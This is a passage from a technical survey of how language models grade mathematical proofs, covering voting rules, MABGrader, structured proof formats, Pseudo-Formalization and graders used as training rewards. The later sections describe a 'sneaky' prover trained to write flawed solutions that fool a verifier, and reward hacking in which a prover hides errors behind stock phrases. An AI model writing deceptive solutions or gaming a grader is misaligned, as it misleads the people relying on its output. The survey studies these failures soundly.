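| Single step, no reference | 0.36 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 1.76 |
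| Matched reference, no scheme | 0.42 | 2.27 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| All five steps | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| Five steps, marks for milestones | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 1.20 |

The grader in the last row uses a scheme that gives credit for proving an intermediate result equivalent to one in the reference. Here too, most of the improvement came from the scheme. But RefGrader generated its own schemes, so the gain can't come from using the experts' scheme, as it partly did in ProofBench. Averaging several single-step marks gave no consistent improvement, so the extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain.

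### Yes-or-no grading without a reference

If reference solutions and marking schemes mainly help with partial credit, a grader that only has to accept or reject proofs should need them less. Naik and colleagues tested six models on accepting or rejecting human-graded olympiad proofs without either aid. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

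The four cheaper models were less accurate than the frontier models mainly because they were more lenient. They accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the invalid proofs but rejected valid proofs at nearly the same rate. They were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. Grayzel found no such gap in accuracy when cheap graders had a reference solution.

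Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. One of the resulting prompts tells the grader to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repair, which uses the grader's habit of filling gaps to detect them. Across 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120b found the error at least once in 137 of 140 invalid proofs, though it found only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. The weaker models evidently had much of the necessary mathematical ability but didn't reliably use it.

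Finding errors this way also produces false alarms, and some of the prompts rejected over a third of valid proofs. A second search therefore looked for a balanced combination of prompts. The resulting grader accepts a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts are favorable, and it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%. It needs no reference, but references helped to develop it, because another model had used them to write the notes that the first search used to check each reported error.

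A reference solution doesn't fix leniency in yes-or-no grading either. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs of two hard USAMO problems. All the proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, and adding a correct solution to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

### Problems with no known solution

An open problem has no reference solution, and Ospanov and colleagues say that writing a good marking scheme without one is an unsolved problem. They suggest the grader could first outline the proof it expects, but for an open problem that outline could easily be wrong. On their USAMO solutions, no model's weighted kappa exceeded 0.53 without a reference solution or marking scheme.

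For an open problem, the gain in partial credit would mostly disappear, but that matters less because the main question is whether the claimed solution is valid. Losing the protection against leniency is more serious. Without aids, o3 overmarked proofs by 1.4 points on average on problems it could not solve, and it is likely to be unable to solve an open problem too.

A stronger model and varied prompts should still improve the grading of research proofs, because neither needs a reference at the time of grading. The gains may well be smaller, since Naik and colleagues measured them on olympiad problems, and a prompt that catches a missing case in a two-page solution may do little for a 50-page paper. Research proofs also cite published theorems and adapt known arguments, and a grader can check those parts against the originals. But it has no reference for the new part of the argument, where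 an error is most likely.

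## Repeated checks and voting rules

Grading the same proof several times and combining the verdicts also helps, even when no reference solution exists. A language model picks each word of its assessment partly at random, so two assessments of the same proof can differ. In one pass, the model may test a doubtful inequality on an example and find that it fails, while in another it may repeat the inequality without checking it.

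When Grayzel had the open model GPT-OSS-120B grade the same 200 olympiad solutions four times, its agreement with the experts ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. Some of this variation may have come from different calls going to different hosting companies. Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model, gave the same verdict three times in a row on only 76.8% of the ProofBench proofs that Naik and colleagues used.

### Averaging, majority vote and the pessimistic rule

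Averaging works for combining marks or for ranking proofs by the share of passes that accept them. For a single verdict, a majority vote rejects a proof if more than half of the passes object, while the pessimistic rule rejects it if even one does.

Suppose that one pass catches the flaw in an invalid proof with probability 0.4 and wrongly rejects a valid proof with probability 0.05. If eight passes are independent, all of them miss the flaw with probability 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.02, so the pessimistic rule rejects 98% of invalid proofs. All eight accept a valid proof with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so the rule also rejects 34% of valid ones. Other cut-offs give other trade-offs:

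| Reject the proof if | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A single pass objects (one pass only) | 40% | 5% |
| At least 5 of 8 object (majority) | 17% | almost none |
| At least 3 of 8 object | 68% | 0.6% |
| At least 2 of 8 object | 89% | 6% |
| At least 1 of 8 objects (pessimistic) | 98% | 34% |

Majority voting catches fewer flaws here than a single pass because it amplifies the more likely verdict, and this grader is more likely to accept an invalid proof than to reject it.

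The best cut-off depends on how many proofs are valid. If only 5 of 100 proofs are valid, a single pass accepts about 62, of which 57 are invalid. The pessimistic rule accepts about five, of which three are valid. A teacher whose students mostly write valid proofs would do better to require two objections before rejecting a proof, which catches most flaws and rejects hardly more valid proofs than a single pass. The 12-prompt grader in the previous section requires eight favorable verdicts, which is also between a majority and unanimity.

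### When the passes share blind spots

The 98% figure assumes that the passes are independent, but repeated passes of one model aren't. Suppose that half of the invalid proofs contain a flaw that each pass catches with probability 0.8, and the other half contain a flaw that no pass catches. One pass still catches 40% of the flaws, but eight passes catch only 50%, and no number of passes would catch more. Shared errors do, however, cause fewer valid proofs to be rejected than independent errors would. If every pass wrongly rejects the same 5% of valid proofs, eight passes still reject only 5%.

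Ospanov and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade each of their 48 USAMO solutions 16 times. All 16 marks agreed on 38 of the solutions, and the majority mark was no more accurate than a single mark. The experiment probably exaggerates the weakness of voting, because it used a low-randomness setting that makes the marks more alike. But Mahdavi and colleagues also found that taking the majority of five verdicts did not stop GPT-5 from accepting some fatally flawed USAMO proofs.

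The prompt can also make a model miss the same error repeatedly. With a reference solution and marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave one worthless solution 7 out of 7 in all 16 attempts. Without them, it listed six major faults and gave the solution an average of 0.69. More votes under the first prompt would not have exposed the error, so varying the prompt can help more than repeating it. Two of Naik and colleagues' error-finding prompts led to different verdicts on 51% of the problems.

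### Checking the whole proof, then its parts

Researchers were already running many checks per proof, including 64 for each candidate in DeepSeekMath-V2. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) then named the pessimistic rule and tested it as a method in its own right. On 300 olympiad solutions, more checks steadily improved the pessimistic rule's results but barely changed those of majority vote.

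Researchers compared three versions of repeated checking. The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof. The vertical version splits the proof into short pieces and checks each one with the full proof as context. The progressive version checks the whole proof first, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as a check finds an error. With three rounds, it needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and only one if the first check finds an obvious error.

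| Grader | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One pass | 0.78 | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-5-mini | Simple, 12 passes | 0.87 | 7.1 cents |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, 3 rounds | 0.85 | 1.4 cents |
| Qwen3-30B | One pass | 0.52 | 0.1 cents |
| Qwen3-30B | Simple, 12 passes | 0.77 | 1.8 cents |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive, 3 rounds | 0.79 | 0.5 cents |

On the full set of 1,000 solutions, the progressive method raised GPT-5-mini's true negative rate from about 66% to 82% and lowered its true positive rate from 92% to 85%. The second change may not be a real loss. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the rejected proofs that the human graders had given full marks:

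| Grader | Critical error found | Minor error | Baseless complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If this is right, the stronger models were often correct where they disagreed with the human marks, and the rule leads them to reject fewer valid proofs than the benchmark suggests. But the method's designers read the proofs themselves. They also concentrated on proofs that the method rejected, and the human graders may have made mistakes on accepted proofs as well. With a weak model like Qwen3-30B, the rule clearly does reject valid proofs.

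The same rule can fail badly when the checks are too fine or too strict. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B split ProofBench proofs into steps and accept a proof only if every step passed. Precision rose from 74% to 89%, but the true positive rate fell from 79% to 36%. Longer proofs create more chances for a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each step, the grader would accept only 36% of valid 20-step proofs. The progressive method makes fewer checks, and its prompt instructs the grader to tolerate minor, easily fixed faults. That instruction matters more under the pessimistic rule than under any other, because a single overly strict check is enough to reject a proof.

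Huang and colleagues also used the rule to improve proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 IMO, checked them, and revised them after each rejection. By the researchers' own marking, its first attempts earned 13 of 42 points. The total rose to 17 after revision with 12 simple passes and to 22 after revision with progressive checks, which used about a quarter less computing. With only six problems, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance, and on Problem 5 both revised solutions scored lower than the original.

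### Three cheap graders

Using different models should make shared blind spots rarer. Grayzel tested this by having three inexpensive open models grade the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. Human experts had passed 341 of these solutions. Each model had a reference solution but no marking scheme.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.815 | 0.812 |
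| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.716 | 0.889 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 0.640 | 0.953 |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 0.744 | 0.912 |
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 0.855 | 0.777 |

The unanimous rule accepted about 62 fewer invalid proofs than majority vote, but it also rejected 46 more valid ones. Someone who wants to build on the accepted proofs would usually prefer the unanimous rule.

All three models passed 310 proofs, but 45 of these, about one in seven, had received a failing human grade. If the models' errors were independent, their individual error rates would predict only about three such proofs. So models from three different companies still make many of the same mistakes, presumably because some flaws are hard for all of them to detect.

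The marking scale explains part of the overlap. Human graders gave 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or 5, which the models could only round down to 1 or up to a passing 6. Some of the human marks are also disputable. When GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing any earlier marks, it failed 15 and passed 10.

Adding a lenient model has little effect on a panel that must agree unanimously to pass a proof. Gemma passed almost everything that the other two models had both passed, and removing it would have changed the verdict on one proof out of 1,000. Three runs of a single model worked nearly as well as the panel. On the sample of 200, requiring all three of GPT-OSS-120B's runs to pass a proof raised its agreement with the experts from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%. The three-model panel averaged 90.2%.

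The unanimous rule did not have the highest overall agreement on the 600 solutions set aside for a final test, although Grayzel had predicted it would. Several rules finished within a percentage point of each other. The same trade-off appeared there and on ProofBench, where unanimity raised precision from 0.786 to 0.887 but cut the true positive rate from 0.819 to 0.585. DeepSeek was the most accurate single grader on the first benchmark but had the lowest kappa of the three on ProofBench, so a panel chosen on one set of proofs needs testing on another.

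The cheap models also agreed with the experts about as often as far more expensive models did. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 87.5% of the 200 solutions, DeepSeek on 86.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B's figure was the best of its four runs, but its average is within half a percentage point of Claude's. It cost $0.0016 per proof, against $0.162 for Claude. The expensive models ranked the solutions more like the experts did, so they may still be worth paying for when partial credit matters.

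### Arguing for every possible mark

Voting cannot correct for leniency if every pass is lenient in the same way, so Ospanov and colleagues looked for a way to make the passes give different results. Their October 2026 study tested 20 models on the USAMO solutions with planted errors, and tested most of the models both with and without references. The most common planted errors were logical gaps, followed by misapplied theorems.

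Their method, MABGrader, borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between trying the machines and returning to the best one so far. In MABGrader, each mark from 0 to 7 is a machine, or "arm":

1. The model writes eight separate defenses, each arguing that one particular mark is the fair one.
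2. The same model, now acting as a judge, rates each defense once from 1 to 5. The program rescales the rating to a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The program repeatedly picks a defense for another rating, up to 16 ratings in all.
4. The mark with the best-rated defense wins, and the lower mark wins a tie.

In the third step, the program picks the mark g with the highest value of

μ_g + c √(2 ln t / N_g)

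where μ_g is the average reward so far, N_g is the number of ratings that defense has had, t is the number of the current round and c is 0.25. The second term is larger for defenses with few ratings, so a single unlucky rating doesn't eliminate a mark.

Suppose that after one rating each, the defense of 5 has a reward of 1 and the defense of 3 has 0.75. In round 9 their values are 1.52 and 1.27, so the judge rates the defense of 5 again. If the second rating gives a reward of only 0.5, its average falls to 0.75 and its value to 1.13. The defense of 3 now has the higher value, 1.29, so the judge rates that one next.

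The table compares MABGrader against 16 votes that use the prompt from ProofGrader, the grader that Ma and colleagues built. Bias is in marks out of 7.

| Model | ProofGrader: weighted kappa | ProofGrader: bias | MABGrader: weighted kappa | MABGrader: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | +1.33 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | +1.89 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
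| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | +2.21 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

The average relative gain in kappa is 26%. All of it comes from the three lenient models. DeepSeek, which already gave marks that were too low, did not improve. None of the four models reached the kappa of 0.76 between the two human annotators.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the defenses rather than the bandit formula. When the judge rated each of Qwen's defenses five times, kappa was 0.56, almost the same as with the formula. The formula's advantage is that it needs 16 ratings instead of 40.

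The tie rule may also contribute. In one solution, an induction index was off by one. Gemini gave 7 in all 16 ordinary gradings, including one that described the error as a typing slip, while the expert gave 5. Under MABGrader, the judge fully accepted the defenses of both 7 and 5, so only the tie rule produced the expert's mark. The rule usefully corrects a lenient model's marks without improving its mathematical judgment. The researchers also chose c using the same 48 solutions, which may slightly overstate the result, and the method needs a reference solution and marking scheme.

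### Where more computing stops helping

Longer reasoning in a single pass helps some models and not others. Grayzel found that GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as much reasoning at its high setting as at its default, but its agreement stayed at 84%.

Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA scaled grading to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. For each of 60 problems, they had models judge eight proofs repeatedly and chose the proof with the highest average verdict. The choices improved as the number of verdicts per proof rose to about 32, then leveled off. Averaging verdicts from several models generally did no better than the best model alone.

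Statistics predicts a plateau of this kind. If a model accepts a proof half the time, the acceptance rate measured over eight passes is typically off by 18 percentage points. With 32 passes the typical error falls to 9 points, and halving it again takes 128 passes. By then chance seldom determines which proof is chosen, and most of the remaining mistakes are shared across passes.

Extra compute can instead be used to compare the graders' reports. Mahdavi and colleagues found that when most grading passes missed an error, at least one often caught it. They had GPT-OSS-120B read its own reports on a proof and choose the best one, which raised precision from 46% to 54% but lowered the true positive rate from 99% to 91%. This is a milder form of the pessimistic rule, since a lone objection counts only if the model chooses the report that contains it.

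When there are hundreds of candidate proofs, it also helps to use less computation on the weak ones. Judging 256 proofs 32 times each takes 8,192 calls to the model. A knockout tournament, in which the model compares proofs in pairs, can reduce them to 16 in 240 comparisons, and judging those 16 proofs 32 times each takes another 512 calls. On a USAMO problem at the limit of GPT-OSS-120B's ability, this combination selected a correct proof half the time, while the smaller-scale baseline never did. This result comes from a single problem, and a tournament can also eliminate the only valid proof before the repeated judging begins.

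## Proof formats designed to make checking easier

Besides repeating checks and taking votes on a proof as written, another way to catch errors is to rewrite the proof so that a faulty step is easier to see. Mathematicians proposed formats for this long before language models could read proofs.

### Leron's levels

In 1983 the mathematics educator Uri Leron suggested writing proofs in levels. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues describe a top level that gives only the main ideas and lower levels that each explain how to carry out the level above. Between levels, a passage called an "elevator" can explain why the proof takes the course it does.

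One of Leron's examples is the theorem that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 3. The top level of such a proof might contain only the claim that if there were finitely many, one could build a number M with a prime factor of this form that is not among them. The next level defines M as four times the product of all those primes, minus 1. The last level gives the details, which are that M has the form 4k + 3, so its prime factors can't all have the form 4k + 1, and that none of the listed primes divides M.

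Leron wanted to help students understand proofs, and wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove his claims. Fuller and colleagues tested them by giving students either a structured or an ordinary version of the same proof. Students who read the structured version were better at recognizing a good summary. They did somewhat worse on the other questions, including those about how the proof justified particular claims, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. In interviews, many students complained that the structured proofs "jumped around".

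Of these, questions about justification are the closest to checking, and the format didn't help with them. But the students were new to the format, and some reviewers thought the structured proof about primes was needlessly complicated. Expert readers who are looking for errors might do better with it.

### Lamport's numbered steps

In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport presents a stricter format he designed to avoid errors. Every step has a number and its own proof, which is either a short paragraph or another list of numbered steps. Each proof cites the facts it uses, and each list ends with an explanation of why its goal follows.

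Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, applies the format to a result from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The result says that if a function f has a positive derivative throughout an interval, then f is increasing there. In prose, the proof runs roughly like this:

> Pick two points a < b in the interval. The mean value theorem gives a point x between them where f′(x) equals (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a). The derivative is positive, so this fraction is too. Since b − a is positive, f(b) > f(a).

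A first attempt at the numbered version looks like this:

1. Pick a < b in the interval. *Proof:* ?
2. At some x between them, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a). *Proof:* step 1 and the mean value theorem.
3. f′(x) > 0. *Proof:* the assumption about f.
4. (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) > 0. *Proof:* steps 2 and 3.
5. f(b) > f(a). *Proof:* steps 1 and 4.

Step 1 has no proof because it can be false. Under Spivak's definition, an interval may contain a single point or none. The argument needs a different first step, which says that it is enough to prove f(b) > f(a) for all a < b in the interval. That step follows from the definition of "increasing" and explains why the remaining steps prove the theorem, which the prose proof leaves to the reader.

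Step 2 hides another gap. The mean value theorem requires f to be continuous from a to b, endpoints included, and neither version mentions this. Lamport fills the gap by giving step 2 its own list:

- 2.1. f is differentiable from a to b. *Proof:* the assumption about f.
- 2.2. f is continuous from a to b. *Proof:* step 2.1, since differentiable functions are continuous.
- 2.3. Step 2 follows. *Proof:* steps 2.1 and 2.2 and the mean value theorem.

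Continuity matters here. If f(0) = 5 and f(x) = x for 0 < x ≤ 1, the derivative is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, yet f(0) is greater than f(1). Spivak's theorem rules this out by assuming a derivative at every point of the interval. Both gaps are therefore easy to fill, and a sensible grader would accept his proof.

### The errors Lamport found

The format can also expose fatal errors. While preparing a class, Lamport found a mistake in a half-page proof in John Kelley's topology textbook. About 20 years later he reread the proof, could see nothing wrong with it and wondered whether he had misremembered. He began rewriting it in his format and found the error again within minutes. A mathematician who later tried the same exercise found the error only when he typed up his proof for Lamport to read, which took hours.

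Lamport also rewrote the proofs in a paper with Martín Abadi. Both had found the original versions convincing, but almost every one contained a serious mistake. The theorems were still true. In their next project, they discovered that several plausible conjectures were false by trying to write structured proofs of them.

These are one enthusiast's recollections, and nobody rewrote the same proofs equally carefully in ordinary prose for comparison. Some of the benefit probably came from the careful rewriting rather than the format. Lamport first found Kelley's mistake before he invented the format, while expanding the half-page proof to five pages.

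Lamport also says that about a third of published mathematics papers contain an incorrect theorem or proof. His evidence is a set of reviews that the algebraist George Bergman wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. According to Lamport's *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), 28 of the 84 reviews report a serious error. Only 11 of those 28, or 13% of all 84, report an incorrect result. Lamport had said in talks that a third of papers contained incorrect theorems, and he corrects that mistake in *Errors in Proofs* (2019).

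This is better evidence than the secondhand remark that half of all papers contain errors, because Bergman read the papers carefully. But the papers all come from Bergman's specialty and are not a random sample, and Lamport alone decided which mistakes were serious. Lamport is somewhat reassured that he counted 17 errors in the first 51 reviews on two occasions, about 25 years apart, but the second time he classified a borderline case so that the total would match. The reviews also can't show how many of the errors Lamport's format would have prevented.

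### Why few mathematicians use the format

In *Making Math More Rigorous*, Lamport (2022) complains that mathematicians have not even begun to change how they write proofs. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that people at his first talk attacked him for trying to take the fun out of mathematics. Scientific American's *Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs* describes similar reactions to a later talk. Some listeners thought the format would damage the beauty of their work, and others thought it might suit simple proofs in teaching but not research.

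Some of the objections Lamport has heard are practical, although he calls them emotional. The proof's author does the extra work, while much of the benefit goes to whoever checks it. Even the short calculus proof takes up about 40% more space in his format. One referee called the style of a long structured proof tedious and said it didn't separate routine steps from surprising ones. Another referee, whom the editor asked to read the proofs in full, found the structure very helpful. Lamport also noticed that readers looking for errors liked the format more than those who wanted to skim.

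### Pseudo-Formalization

A language model can do the extra work instead. In Pseudo-Formalization, a method that Barkallah and colleagues developed at Stanford, a model rewrites a finished proof as modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them in ordinary mathematical language. Lamport's step 2 would make a good module. Its premises are that a < b and that f is differentiable on the interval, its conclusion is the equation for f′(x), and its argument is the list from 2.1 to 2.3.

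A dependency graph records which modules use other modules' conclusions. It can't contain a cycle, because a proof in which A relies on B and B relies on A is circular. A separate tree records which assumptions a module inherits. For example, a lemma inside a section that begins "let n be odd" may assume that n is odd.

The checking has four stages:

1. The model rewrites the proof as modules, then compares them with the original and corrects any discrepancies it finds.
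2. It checks each module separately. It assumes that any results the module cites are true, but checks that the module applies them correctly.
3. A final call to the model, the calibrator, compares the reported faults with the original proof. It decides which faults are real and gives a verdict.
4. The procedure runs several times and combines the verdicts under the pessimistic rule.

On competition problems, the model also uses the second stage to classify each fault as a genuine gap, an acceptable omission or a slip that a small correction would fix.

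Short modules limit how much text the model has to read at once. Suppose no premise list, conclusion or argument is longer than L characters, and assumptions pass down through at most D levels. The text needed to check one module is then at most proportional to L(L + D + 1), however long the whole proof is. This doesn't guarantee an accurate check, but Barkallah and colleagues expect better accuracy because language models tend to perform worse on longer inputs.

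One of their examples is a faulty solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. Early on, the solution shows that a certain set S can't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, which doesn't follow. The set {1, −2}, for instance, contains no number together with its negative, but its members have different signs.

A reader of a long solution may remember the earlier result only as "something about signs" and wrongly accept the lemma. The modular version puts the exact earlier statement next to the argument that uses it, and the model correctly rejected the lemma.

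### How well it finds errors

Barkallah and colleagues count "contains an error" as the positive result, so their figures need converting. For whole proofs, their recall is the true negative rate. Their precision is the share of rejected proofs that are invalid, not the share of accepted proofs that are valid. The example grader in the first section has a precision of about 50%, but it would be 97% by their definition.

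They compared the method with a plain check, in which the same model reads the original proof in one call:

| | Plain check | Pseudo-Formalization |
|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs: incorrect steps found in eight runs | about 90% | about 90% |
| Competition proofs: cost per proof and run | 1.9 cents | 16.5 cents |
| arXiv papers: cost per paper and run | 9.5 cents | 97 cents |
| Refereed proofs: known errors found in one run | 54% | 66% |
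| Refereed proofs: complaints that match a known error, one run | 76% | 77% |

The competition proofs are the 200 in Hard2Verify. Over eight runs, Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than the plain check. On whole proofs, its true negative rate was much higher, but its rejections were not consistently more reliable.

Eight plain checks use about as much compute as one run of Pseudo-Formalization, so comparing the two methods at equal numbers of runs favors Pseudo-Formalization. Barkallah and colleagues say that using more compute on plain checks can't produce the same improvement.

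The arXiv papers form a new benchmark, ArxivMathGradingBench, of 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. The errors varied in severity. One author reported that the proof of a lemma was wrong and that the main result might be false, while another corrected a calculation that didn't affect the main results. The graders read the uncorrected versions.

Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and made several complaints per paper that matched no known error. Pseudo-Formalization found more of the errors with fewer unmatched complaints. On a subset of 35 papers, it did better with both a smaller and a larger model.

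The number of unmatched complaints overstates the false alarms, because some may identify real errors that the authors never mentioned. But the benchmark can also give too much credit. It records only where each error is, so a complaint about the right theorem counts as correct even if its reasoning is wrong. Because every paper contains an error, the benchmark also can't measure the true positive rate.

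A smaller benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, also includes referees' descriptions of 24 errors. It consists of 16 AI-written research proofs from the second round of First Proof, 13 flawed and three correct. Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which probably excluded some of the hardest to judge. For this test they used the stronger GPT-5.5 and let it search the web for the exact statements of cited theorems.

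In a single run, Pseudo-Formalization found about three more of the 24 errors than the plain check did. Further runs raised the share it found from 66% to 71%, while the plain check barely improved. However, GPT-5.5 also decided which complaints matched the referees' errors. The researchers reviewed eight of the matches it had accepted for Pseudo-Formalization and disagreed with two. A difference of three errors is therefore weak evidence on its own, though the larger tests also favored Pseudo-Formalization.

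### Which parts of the method matter

Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated the Hard2Verify test:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the modules with the original | Slightly worse than the full method, but about a quarter cheaper |
| Modules checked together in one call | Better than the plain check, worse than the full method |
| All reported faults accepted as real | Worse than the plain check |
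| Original steps checked separately, with the whole proof as context | Fewer false alarms, but six runs needed to find as many errors as one plain check |
| Original steps checked separately, without the rest of the proof | Worse still |

The modules presumably help because they state assumptions that the original solution leaves implicit. Dividing the work into many small checks doesn't explain the improvement. Solutions average 9.3 original steps and 9.9 modules, yet checking the steps separately was much less effective, and the modules help even when the model checks them all together.

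The result is poor without the calibrator's judgment because many of the reported faults are false alarms. Some are trivial complaints about the original, and others come from mistakes in the rewriting.

### When the rewriting changes the proof

When a model rewrites a proof, the result may be better or worse than the original. For example, a student may go from n · n = 3x straight to "3 divides n" without giving a reason. If the model adds "because 3 is prime", the check will accept a proof that the student didn't give. If the model drops a condition that the author stated, such as that n is odd, the check may reject a valid proof.

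The calibrator can dismiss a false complaint by finding the missing condition in the original proof. A silent repair is harder to detect because it removes the fault that would have caused a complaint. The calibrator may look for errors that the module checks missed in the competition proofs and arXiv papers, but for the refereed proofs it may only confirm or dismiss existing complaints. To save money, the researchers reused one rewritten version of each refereed proof for all the repeated checks, so any repair in it would affect every run.

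Under the instructions, the model must not repair, strengthen or add anything. For the refereed proofs, if the author asserts a step without a reason, the module must also assert it without one or give its argument as "None". The model must also keep any admission that the proof is incomplete, and the author's names for objects, since a name for something that doesn't exist may reveal an error.

A model also checks whether these instructions were followed, but it may overlook a repair that seems natural. If it still finds discrepancies after three attempts to rewrite a competition proof, or five for an arXiv paper, the procedure continues with the flawed version. Removing this check had little effect on Hard2Verify results, and it is unclear from this test whether that is because the rewriting was usually faithful or because the check missed many of the changes.

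### Training models to write checkable solutions

Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs as modules from the start, which would avoid the rewriting. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) showed that training can make solutions to grade-school word problems easier for people to check.

A model trained only to get the right final answer became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

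The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then learns to write correct solutions that score well in a "helpful" role, and incorrect solutions that score well in a "sneaky" role. The next round trains the verifier on these solutions, so the incorrect ones gradually stop scoring well.

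Suppose a solution scores 0.8 above the average for its batch. A helpful prover gets a reward of 0.8 if the answer is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong, and a sneaky prover gets the reverse. In either role, a solution that scores no better than average gets −1, so the prover always has a reason to be convincing.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. The contractors found the sneaky solutions increasingly hard to judge, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

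After this training, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that researchers call the "legibility tax". The method worked with verifiers whose training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. With a much smaller verifier, the training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

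The results may not carry over to proofs. "Correct" here meant having the right final answer, so a solution that reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by canceling the sixes would count as correct. The training also needs an answer key, which many proof problems don't have.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate translator to make its solutions easier to check. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy. But the translator has to preserve the solver's mistakes as well as its correct steps, a difficulty Pseudo-Formalization also faces. The researchers left measuring the benefit to human readers for future work, so the evidence that people benefit still comes from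 contractors judging grade-school solutions in 45 seconds.

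## Model graders as a training reward

Kirchner and colleagues could check their prover's solutions against an answer key. Most proof problems have no key, so developers training a model to write better proofs often use a grader's mark as the reward.

In this use of reinforcement learning, a model called the prover writes several proofs of the same theorem, and the grader marks each one. A training program then adjusts the prover so that proofs with above-average marks become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the grader gives 1 to four of 16 proofs and 0 to the rest. The average is 0.25, so the program raises the probability of each accepted proof with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of each rejected one with a weight of 0.25. It repeats this over thousands of problems.

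### How training amplifies a grading error

If one of the four accepted proofs contains a fatal error, training reinforces it as much as the three valid ones. The harm depends on the kind of mistake the grader makes.

A grader that is equally lenient with every proof does little harm. Adding one point to every mark also raises the average by one, so no proof gains an advantage. *QED-Nano* therefore compares candidate graders only by how far each mark lies above or below the average for its problem. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, because they favor no particular kind of proof.

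A grader's serious mistakes are those that depend on how the proof is written. Suppose a grader catches every error except those hidden behind "a routine calculation shows", and 10% of invalid proofs have only errors of this kind. Its true negative rate is 90%. But training now rewards the model for writing that phrase instead of a calculation that visibly fails. If such proofs grow to half of all invalid proofs, the true negative rate falls to 50%, although the grader has not changed. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

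A grader's precision falls on hard problems, where few of the prover's attempts are valid. If 1% of attempts are valid, even with a grader that accepts 95% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones, only 16% of the accepted proofs are valid, so most of the reinforcement goes to invalid proofs.

### Training the grader in DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write and grade proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from an online forum and had an earlier model write proofs. Experts graded a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to proofs with fatal errors or severe gaps.

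The grader learned from these marks by reinforcement learning too. It reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, then writes an analysis and gives a mark. Its reward is

1 − |grader's mark − expert's mark|

so if the expert gave 0, a grader earns 1 for giving 0, 0.5 for giving 0.5 and nothing for giving 1.

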